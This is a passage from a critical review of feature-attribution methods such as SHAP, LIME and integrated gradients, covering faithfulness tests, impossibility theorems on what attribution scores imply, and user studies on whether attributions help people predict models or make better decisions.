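This notice would fail the comprehensiveness test, because removing late payments and inquiries lowers the score by 5.5, while removing late payments and credit use lowers it by 7. It would pass the sufficiency test, since no other pair adds as much as 5.5 by itself. In the first loan example, the Shapley list passed only the comprehensiveness test, so neither test consistently favours Shapley values.

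Removing factors one at a time also doesn't work in every case. If the lender adds a penalty when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty unchanged, so neither factor seems to contribute to it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports some choices, such as using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but does not settle how to treat joint effects.

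Their position is persuasive, but it lets a lender choose the test after seeing the results, and the lender may well find one that its explanations pass. A good result means much only if the lender stated the intended claim and the matching test in advance.

### Planted answers

Conflicts between tests would matter less if the right answer were known. In the husky experiment it more or less was, because the researchers had chosen photographs that would make the classifier detect snow. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, did something similar for tables of numbers, with 5,000 artificial cases, 20 features and three classes. A formula assigned the classes using five or six of the features, and the rest were noise. Katakam trained neural networks on the cases and compared each attribution's ranking with a "true" ranking derived from the formula:

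| Method | Linear formula | Nonlinear formula | Formula with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The numbers are average rank correlations, so 1 would be perfect. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters the gradients to keep patterns common in the training data, then multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's distance from its average. LIME did well only on the linear formula, as expected, since it fits a straight line. When features interacted, SHAP gave half of its total score to features whose true score was zero.

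Scoring attributions against a planted answer relies on the model having learned the planted rule. On the two harder tasks, the networks classified every training case correctly but only about 85% of new ones, so they had memorised some noise along with the formula. If a network used a noise feature, an attribution that correctly included that feature would score lower. Katakam scored only the cases that the network classified correctly, which reduces the problem but can't remove it, because a network can classify a case correctly without following the planted rule.

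The "true" scores also depend on a choice about how to treat interactions. For the two harder tasks, Katakam computed them by multiplying each feature by the formula's gradient. For a class with the score $x_0x_1 + x_2$, if $x_0$ and $x_1$ are both 1 and $x_2$ is 0.8, the true scores are 1, 1 and 0.8. Shapley's rule splits the product equally, so with independent features that average zero it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and $x_2$ moves from last place to first. This is scored as an error in the benchmark, though it is only a different way of treating interactions. The choice also favours AGOP-IxG, which is a gradient multiplied by an input.

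For real data, Katakam used the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test. It ranks the features for the whole model, replaces the highest-ranked ones with their averages, trains a new model on the altered data and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining avoids strange inputs, since the new model has seen inputs with features replaced in this way. On census data about income, accuracy started at 81.5%. Averaged over removals of up to half the features, it was between 78.8% and 80.1% for all five methods. On credit-card data, it started at 77.4% and averaged between 74.9% and 76.7%. Integrated gradients came first on the census data and LIME on the credit-card data.

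Katakam takes the near-tie to mean that the methods find comparably important features, but it could also mean that the test can't distinguish between the methods. If a lender's records hold the card balance in both dollars and cents, deleting one column won't reduce a retrained model's performance, however heavily the original model relied on it. ROAR assumes that the information a feature carries indicates how much the model uses it, which fails when features overlap. It also doesn't evaluate explanations of individual cases, which are what most users of attributions want.

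### What a score implies about a small change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients, one cannot safely infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score near zero that the feature makes no difference. People often make these inferences. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

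The proof has four premises:

- The method is complete, which is another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom.
- The method is linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, such as those made of straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size can produce these.
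- The baseline puts some weight on values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

One feature is enough to see the problem. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from the share of her credit limit that an applicant has used. She has used 50%, the reference applicant has used 10%, and her predicted risk is 40%. Completeness forces her score to be 40 minus the reference applicant's risk. Four possible models (with invented numbers) are:

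| Model | Risk at 10% used | At 45% | At 50% | At 55% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 38% | 40% | 42% | +10 |
| B | 30% | 42% | 40% | 38% | +10 |
| C | 50% | 38% | 40% | 42% | −10 |
| D | 40% | 38% | 40% | 42% | 0 |

Models A and B give her the same score, even though using slightly less credit would lower her risk under A and raise it under B. Models A, C and D give her three different scores, even though they behave identically for inputs close to hers. The score depends on how the model behaves at 10%, which has no bearing on the effect of a small change at 50%.

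With more features, the proof uses a model that ignores all but one of them. Linearity and completeness then require that feature's score to equal the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline. The model can vary freely outside the neighbourhood of the case, so any behaviour inside the neighbourhood can occur with any score.

Therefore, no rule for guessing the local behaviour from the score can be reliable across all these models. If a rule's worst-case probability of correctly identifying a rising model is $p$, its worst-case probability of correctly identifying a falling model is at most $1-p$. Random guessing that ignores the score could do as well. The theorem limits what a reader can infer from SHAP and integrated gradients, which both meet its conditions. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable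 conditions. The theorem also concerns a single fixed model, whereas the impossibility result of Caraker and colleagues concerns rankings that change between models.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common, not limited to rare worst cases or arbitrary curves. They prove that for a simple family of curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution score has the opposite sign to the local slope in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, to see which direction raised the output and which features mattered. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting these results in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the five tabular datasets,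 but no method did well on the three image datasets.

The tasks favour methods that describe only how the model behaves near the case being explained, and a gradient by definition gives the effect of very small changes. The results still count against SHAP, because people do use it to answer such questions. But the experiments don't show that SHAP's scores misstate why a prediction differs from the baseline.

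Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about changes by running the model on the changed input. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off her card would help, the lender can enter a balance of zero and check the output. This gets harder when many features can change at once, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1% change in output from a 5% change in ten pixels, with over 90% reliability, takes about 20,000 runs, even for a model whose output can't change abruptly.

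Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) also found that SHAP predicted direction poorly, in this case for features inside a network. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, they trained small classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from the internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. They used SHAP to score those features, then boosted each one and measured how far the language model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". The rank correlation between SHAP's scores and the size of the shift was modest, at 0.26 to 0.28, and the correlation with its direction was indistinguishable from zero. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two models, since the scores explained the classifiers while the boosts acted on the language model. SHAP and the gradient methods also agreed with one another much better than they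 agreed with the measured effects, which suggests that agreement between methods is not a reliable test of faithfulness.

### High scores for irrelevant features

Another criticism uses the logical definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows that a feature meets this definition exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values one could change to alter the prediction. An irrelevant feature is therefore unnecessary both for guaranteeing the prediction and for changing it.

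Their main example amounts to an alarm with four switches, which rings if switch 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. In the case to be explained, all four are off, so the alarm is silent. Switch 1 is irrelevant to this outcome, because the alarm is always silent when the other three are off. Turning on any one of those three would make it ring. But if all combinations of switch positions are equally likely, the Shapley values are +0.17 for switch 1 and −0.12 for each of the others, so the irrelevant switch has the largest score.

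Switch 1's score reflects a real change in the chance of an alarm, which doubles from the base value of 3/16 to 3/8 once switch 1 is known to be off. The score therefore counts towards ringing, but the scores of the other three switches together outweigh it. A lender that sorted features by sign before listing reasons would not name switch 1 as a reason for the silence. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence of the score because switch 1 plays no part in either producing the silence or ending it.

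They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on-off features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened for only 10% of all inputs, and for about 1% if the two scores must have the same sign. An irrelevant feature had the largest score for 0.16% of inputs. Few real models resemble a randomly chosen function, so these figures don't estimate how often a lender's chart would mislead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of on-off features.

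*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example where sorting by sign doesn't help. A model with two on-off features returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$. In the case to explain, both features are 1, so the output is 1, and only a change to $x_1$ could alter the output.

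| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the output by 0.25, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues show that the same problem occurs beyond on-off features, with similar examples for continuous models.

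One reply, from the critics themselves, is that the fault lies in the value function and not in Shapley's rule (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*). They replace the average output with a value function that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Shapley's rule then gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. In the alarm example, switches 2, 3 and 4 get a third each and switch 1 gets nothing.

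This fixes the examples, but the new scores leave out much of what a bar chart normally shows. Learning another feature can never undo a guarantee, so no score can be negative. The applicant in the first chart would therefore not learn that her income had helped her. For a yes-or-no decision, a narrow refusal and an overwhelming one can get the same scores. A guarantee also has to hold for every possible input, so a single unrealistic combination of values can make a feature relevant.

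The scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. Any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features is at least as hard to compute. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' software checks for guarantees only within a sample of inputs, so it would miss a counterexample outside the sample.

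The other reply is that Shapley values track the average output and so measure something other than relevance. This is correct, and in the two-feature model $x_2$ did move the average. The counterexamples therefore show only that the scores are unfaithful as a list of what could have changed the prediction, not that they are unfaithful as a description of averages. But many readers will take a chart of "important features" to be such a list. If it shows a zero beside the only feature that could have changed the outcome, they will wrongly conclude that the feature couldn't have changed it, even if every number is exact.

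The same distinction answers the objection from Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem concerns small changes, not the gap between a prediction and its baseline. Choosing another baseline does little to avoid the theorem, which covers every baseline that puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of the case.

Létoffé and colleagues compared their scores with SHAP's on eleven datasets. They measured how much the two top-five lists overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the highest ranks. The average ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They see "essentially no correlation" in these results, which is too strong for the irises, and conclude that the most significant findings based on SHAP need reassessment. That follows for findings that treat a score as evidence of what would happen if a feature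 changed, such as the clinical-trial conclusion about entry criteria, but not for findings that use the scores only to account for the gap between a prediction and the average.

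## Do attributions help people predict a model or make better decisions?

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to test whether attributions help. In forward simulation, people predict what a model will output, on the theory that anyone who understands a model can anticipate it. In decision experiments, people do a task that has a right answer, such as spotting fraud, and researchers compare their results with and without attributions. Attributions have helped much more in forward simulation than in decision experiments, partly because a bar chart of attributions can reveal the model's output.

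### Adding up the bars

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, showed 335 online participants five facts about a wine, a patch of forest or a person, and asked which of two classes a model would choose. One group saw only the facts. A second group also saw bars for each feature's importance, which did not show the direction of its effect. A third saw ordinary attributions, whose bars pointed towards one class or the other. Everyone practised on 20 cases with feedback, in two rounds of ten. After each round, the groups with explanations predicted new cases both with the bars in view and without them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

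| | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw an explanation | 68 | 58 | 61 |
| Importance bars in view | 80 | 62 | 65 |
| Importance bars hidden | 74 | 59 | 69 |
| Attributions in view | 86 | 95 | 84 |
| Attributions hidden | 80 | 57 | 67 |

People who saw attributions scored 17 to 37 percentage points higher than the group without explanations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 20 students to think aloud during the same task. Everyone who saw attributions settled on adding up the bars on each side, paying most attention to the longest, and choosing the side with the larger total. With SHAP, this nearly gives the answer, because the scores and the base value add up to the model's prediction. The forest group saw SHAP scores and got 95% right. The other two groups got 84% and 86% with LIME scores, which need not add up to the prediction. The models and data also differed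 between groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

People can add up a model's attribution bars without knowing anything about the model. When the bars were removed, the forest group fell to 57%, no better than people who had never seen an explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people retained what they had learned from explanations after the explanations were removed, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of their six comparisons (importance bars for wine). On the income data, people trained with attributions kept an 11-point advantage, but it was not significant. The study may have been too small to settle the question, because only about one participant in seven, or roughly 16 people per dataset, was assigned to the group without explanations.

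Bars without a direction were harder to use because people had to remember from earlier cases which way each feature pushed. Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote a computer model of each way of reasoning the students had described, with limits on memory and attention, and checked which model best matched each person's answers. In sessions with importance bars, the best match was adding up the bars with remembered directions 37–39% of the time and ignoring the bars 22–35% of the time. A few people treated the lengths of the bars as facts about the wine, reasoning that "if Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol" then the wine is type 1.

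### How faithful does an attribution have to be?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants looked at jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. A peak in one short stretch of the curve meant A, and a valley there meant B. A heatmap marked the stretch but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley, so it did not give away the answer. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, which made the right stretch hard to find without the heatmap.

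Baer and colleagues generated the predictions with a rule they wrote themselves rather than a trained model, so they knew exactly what a faithful explanation would be. They made the explanation less faithful by shifting the highlight sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct part of the curve. Each participant saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then made predictions for 20 more without it.

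| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Reducing the overlap from full to 70% lowered accuracy by 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), or about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect for this kind of experiment. Reducing it from 70% to 55% made almost no further difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more.

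The comparison between 100% and 85% is inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. Scores in the top group varied more than they expected, so the chance of detecting a difference of that size in this comparison was closer to two in three.

Participants who saw fully correct heatmaps were also more divided than the averages show. Of these 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while most of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Fully correct heatmaps made it possible to learn the rule, but more than half of the people who had them did not learn to use them well. Of the 23 who did, only 12 could say what the rule was. Nine described a different pattern,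 such as a general trend, and two described none.

This is the best evidence so far that faithfulness matters to the reader, since only the highlight's position differed between groups. Every participant had a heatmap, so the study doesn't show whether a 70% heatmap is worse than none. The percentages also don't correspond to scores from deletion or insertion tests, so a developer who raises such a score by 15% can't use this table to find the benefit. Real attributions also go wrong in other ways. A highlight that slides off a peak shows only one side of it, which looks like a slope and could mislead people more than errors scattered over the whole curve.

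### The feeling of understanding

People often believe they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in people using SHAP. Their participants played private lenders on a website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online, and they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at each stage:

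| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | (skipped) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test showed participants facts about borrowers but no SHAP values. On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

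The supervised group's earlier drop in ratings is stronger evidence than the drop at the end, because anyone who does badly in a test is likely to rate their own understanding lower, whatever they studied. Nearly half of the supervised group lowered their ratings after trying to write down what they had learned, before anyone had marked anything. The online participants spent less time writing and mostly kept their ratings. No group took the test without having seen SHAP, so the study can't show whether SHAP helped people predict the model.

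Six people thought aloud while they explored the table, and their comments suggest where the false confidence came from. They built general rules from a few striking rows. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risks, but missed that gender also had an effect. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much, and a table of single-feature scores gave them little help with this.

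Baer and colleagues found a similar gap. With a fully correct heatmap, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps that were 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups performed hardly better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with performance (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmap was fully correct, and were mostly unrelated to it otherwise. Users of a real system cannot see how correct an explanation is, so they cannot reliably report whether they have learned anything from it.

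### Eight kinds of Shapley value in fraud review

The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured people's decisions directly. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from real card payments and from public data on credit, home loans, income and risks in pregnancy. For each case, the reviewer saw the facts and the model's score, then decided whether it was a risk. Most reviews also included a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, plus short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The chart format stayed the same, and only the rule for filling in absent features varied.

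The results are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from reviewing without an explanation. Clarity can only be rated when there is an explanation, so its baseline of 1 is the average over all reviews with one.

| Absent features take | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values spread evenly over a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
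| Values from one past case (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from separate past cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with certain model scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant had a reliable effect on accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence. An odds ratio of 1.58 means that a reviewer who would have felt strongly confident in half of the cases without a chart would feel that way in 61% of them with one. No variant reliably saved time on the slowest cases.

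"No improvement" here means that the study did not detect one. For the variant with the highest accuracy, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.81 to 1.74. A reviewer who was right 75% of the time unaided could be right from 71% to 84% of the time with the chart. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for most variants, but a modest one is still possible. The study included only five professionals, so it provides little evidence about whether experts respond differently.

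Oliveira e Silva and colleagues think these results show a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The risk is plausible, but they inferred it from the gap between confidence and accuracy. They don't report how often people followed a wrong score with and without a chart, which would measure over-reliance directly. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company that has no obvious reason to want a finding that explanations don't improve decisions. The review data are public, but the payment records are private.

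### Do faithfulness scores predict what people get from a chart?

In the same study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the usual faithfulness tests on the eight variants. Filling in zeros did best on the deletion test, but reviewers found those charts the least clear. The variant based on cases with certain model scores did best on the insertion test, but reviewers found it confusing too. The variant they found clearest tied for the lowest insertion score. When the researchers compared individual cases, adjusting for case difficulty and reviewer experience, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence.

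A reviewer can find a chart clear even when it is wrong. Lenders would most like to know whether more faithful charts lead to better decisions. This study could hardly have shown that, because accuracy barely varied between the charts, leaving little difference for a faithfulness score to predict.

One of its results needs particular care. Designers often assume that a chart is easier to use when a few features account for most of the total. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that "sparsity" went with lower confidence, which would contradict this. But they measure sparsity as

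$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}}$$

This ratio is 1 when one feature has all the credit and 2 when four features share it equally, so a lower ratio means a sparser chart. If they put the ratio into their statistical model unchanged, a negative estimate means that people were more confident with sparser charts, the opposite of the stated conclusion. They don't say whether they reversed the scale, and the averages for the eight variants don't show which reading is right, because sparsity and confidence are almost unrelated across them. The result supports neither view until someone checks the coding.

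In an earlier image study described by Baer and colleagues, Colin and others had people learn from heatmaps how a classifier behaved and then predict its output. They found no clear relation between a method's faithfulness scores and how well people did, and on some datasets people did worse with the more faithful methods. Nguyen and others found no relation between faithfulness and the accuracy of people working alongside a classifier. These studies compared real attribution methods, whose heatmaps also differ in how busy they look, and people can often recognise what is in a picture whatever the heatmap shows. Either problem could hide a real benefit from faithfulness. The sliding highlight avoids both, which is a reason to give Baer and colleagues' result more weight, although it comes from one artificial task.

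### Following the model when it is wrong

An explanation that makes people follow all of a model's advice will raise their average accuracy whenever the model is more accurate than they are, so average accuracy can't show whether the explanation helps them tell good advice from bad. Most earlier studies that found a benefit from explanations used a model much more accurate than people, according to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and others. Bansal and his colleagues designed their own experiments so that people and the AI could each contribute something. People working with the AI did better than either alone on every task, but explanations gave no apparent benefit over showing how confident the AI was.

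According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2021) found in a series of large experiments that explanations could make people worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an explanation separately from the effect of the AI's advice. They gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a heatmap or a written explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, while confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed (3.66 to 3.61). The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

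A second experiment had 100 participants and an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. People working alone got 24.6% right. With the AI's answer, they got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. Most people would have done at least as well by copying the AI every time.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who read a written explanation. The apparent difference in over-reliance is large, but the differences among the groups just missed significance (p = 0.055). Each group had 20 people who each saw four wrong answers, so the percentages represent 30 and 13 puzzles out of 80. Experiments on over-reliance often have too few observations, because researchers can measure it only when the model is wrong and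 each person sees few errors.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a recent meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which about half of the studies provided an explanation. On average, explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. This average covers many kinds of explanation and task, so explanations may still have helped in some cases.

### Where explanations did help

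Guo and colleagues explain when an attribution can help. An attribution is computed from the case and the model's prediction, so it contains no information that these two lack. A perfect reasoner who had both, and who knew how cases relate to outcomes, would gain nothing from it. An explanation can therefore help only people who don't already make full use of the case. The most it can add is the difference between the best possible decisions and the ones people already make, which researchers can estimate before testing any explanation.

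They applied this to two older experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, people's judgments captured only about a fifth of the available improvement over guessing the likelier answer every time, so there was plenty left to gain. In the second, which came from Bansal's study, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. There the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgments didn't already reflect. The effects on accuracy, in percentage points, were:

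| Task | Explanation | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | LIME heatmap | +10 | +7 to +13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar past reviews | +8 | +4 to +11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 | +3 to +10 |
| Book reviews | Reasons for the likelier answer | +1 | 0 to +2 |
| Beer reviews | Reasons for the likelier answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |

The pattern fits the account well, but the random heatmap, which highlighted words without regard to the model, did nearly as well as LIME, so most of LIME's benefit may not come from faithfulness. Any highlighting may make people slow down, or make the software look more competent so that they follow it more often. Following it more often helps people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one. Without the random heatmap for comparison, researchers would have attributed all ten points to LIME.

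The clearest success in Cohen and colleagues' work came from explanations that were not attributions. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5, again right six times out of ten:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
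| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the last group did better than the AI alone. Its members accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, as explanations are supposed to help people do. But they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Although the groups again had only 20 people each, the difference in overall accuracy was significant.

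The task probably explains much of the contrast with the puzzles. A reader can check a written argument against the question step by step and may spot a bad step, even if the argument doesn't describe how the AI reached its answer. A heatmap over a puzzle shows where the model was sensitive to the picture but not what rule it applied there, so the reader has little to check. Fok and Weld have argued that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the advice. Guo and colleagues think this is too narrow, since an explanation can also help by showing that a model is unreliable, so people rely on their own knowledge instead.

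Attributions were part of an AI tool that helped professionals in sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings, a slow task on which experts often disagree. They sometimes worked alone, sometimes with an AI that only marked events, and sometimes with a transparent version that also showed its confidence and which signals, within a one-minute window, had contributed to each detection. The AI's help was available either from the start or as a check after the person had finished. When used as a check, the transparent version improved the median score for finding the right events by about 30% compared with the version that only marked events. Seven of the eight professionals said they would adopt the system with minor changes or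 none.

Unlike in the fraud study, these professionals could look at the marked stretch of the recording and judge for themselves whether it showed an awakening, and in the successful condition they had formed their own view first. Buçinca and others, cited by Kraft and colleagues, also found that people defer less to wrong advice when the software makes them stop and think. Getting help only after forming a view took longer, however, and most of the professionals preferred having it from the start.

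The result has two limitations besides the small number of people. The transparent version combined attributions with confidence scores, so it is unclear how much the attributions contributed, and Bansal's experiments suggest that confidence scores alone may account for much of the benefit. The score also measured agreement with the clinical standard on which the AI had been trained, so people who moved towards the AI's answers would tend to score higher for that reason alone.

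Experience may matter as well. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Gaube and others in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones gained nothing significant. We would expect this from Guo and colleagues' account, since an expert has less left to extract from the case. It gives less reason to hope that attributions will help specialists supervise a model.

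### Stand-in tasks and short sessions

Forward simulation is popular because it is inexpensive to run and has a definite right answer, the model's output. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to whether attributions improve decisions. The models in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study were wrong in 12% to 21% of cases, and a participant who predicted them perfectly would have reproduced all of those errors. A loan officer needs to know when the model is wrong, and she can't learn that by adding up the bars in its attribution chart. In Baer and colleagues' experiment the simulated AI was never wrong, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task. They propose varying the explanation's faithfulness and the AI's correctness separately, to see whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals bad reasoning. The husky experiment tried something similar with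 its snow detector.

Failure in a stand-in task is easier to interpret than success. If people can't predict a model that follows one simple rule, even with a perfect heatmap, they are unlikely to understand a lender's model from a chart of its top features. This inference has limits, because a loan officer knows a lot about debt and income, while nobody has experience with the curves Baer and colleagues used.

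Most participants also spent very little time on the explanations. In Chromik and colleagues' study, the online group explored the SHAP table for 3.8 minutes on average, and the supervised group for 9.8 minutes. Half of Baer and colleagues' participants finished the experiment in just over 12 minutes. One of Chromik and colleagues' participants said that repeating the task would have helped them understand much better, which may be true or may be another case of the illusion.

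The fraud study offers a little evidence on the effect of practice, since each participant reviewed about a hundred cases. Participants became considerably faster as they went on, but not detectably more accurate. A hundred cases is few compared with a career in fraud detection, during which an analyst may eventually learn which alerts were false and which explanations came with them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not capture that kind of learning. It also could not show whether analysts would stop reading the charts after the first few weeks.

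## Would interactions, stories or what-if statements serve users better than a ranked list?

Most people in these experiments saw scores for single features, as a list, a bar chart or a heatmap. The problem may be the format. An explanation could also show which features act together, describe the prediction in words, or state what would have changed it.

Interaction scores describe a model more fully, but there are more of them. Ten features have ten individual scores, 55 scores once pairs are added, and 1,023 if every group gets one. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) gives an example from one prediction of a bike-rental model. The full set of n-Shapley values contained 751 nonzero scores, and temperature took part in positive and negative interactions of equal strength. The ordinary SHAP chart was short but also confusing, because winter appeared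 to increase bike rentals and a medium temperature to reduce them.

### Grouping the features that interact

Xu and colleagues' method, iSHAP, puts each feature in exactly one group and gives each group one score. Ten features can form groups in 115,975 ways, so the method first rules most of them out:

1. For each pair of features, it samples coalitions of the other features, measures the pair's joint effect in each, and tests statistically whether the average differs from zero.
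2. It draws a line between every pair that passes the test. Features may share a group only if a chain of lines connects them.
3. Among the groupings $\Pi$ that remain, it looks for the one that minimises

$$\Bigl(f(x)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{G\in\Pi}\bigl[v(G)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{G\in\Pi}\frac{|G|(|G|-1)}{2}$$

4. It treats each group as a single player and computes the groups' Shapley values.

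The first term is the squared gap between the prediction and what the groups add up to when each acts alone. The second charges $\lambda$ for every two features in the same group, which keeps the groups small. In the loan example with the extra 6-point effect, where the prediction is 48 points above the base value, the main candidates are:

| Grouping | Sum of the groups' separate effects | Squared gap | Pairs sharing a group |
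|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature alone | 22 | 676 | 0 |
| Payment and balance together, tenure alone | 42 | 36 | 1 |
| All three together | 48 | 0 | 3 |

If $\lambda$ is between 18 and 640, the middle grouping is best. The missed payment and high balance together then score 33, and the short tenure scores 15. The applicant sees two bars instead of the six that an index for single features and pairs would give her. The two bars still add up to 48, whereas Archipelago's scores of 30 and 12 left out 6 points. With a $\lambda$ below 18, she would see a single bar of 48, which would not explain how the features contributed to the total.

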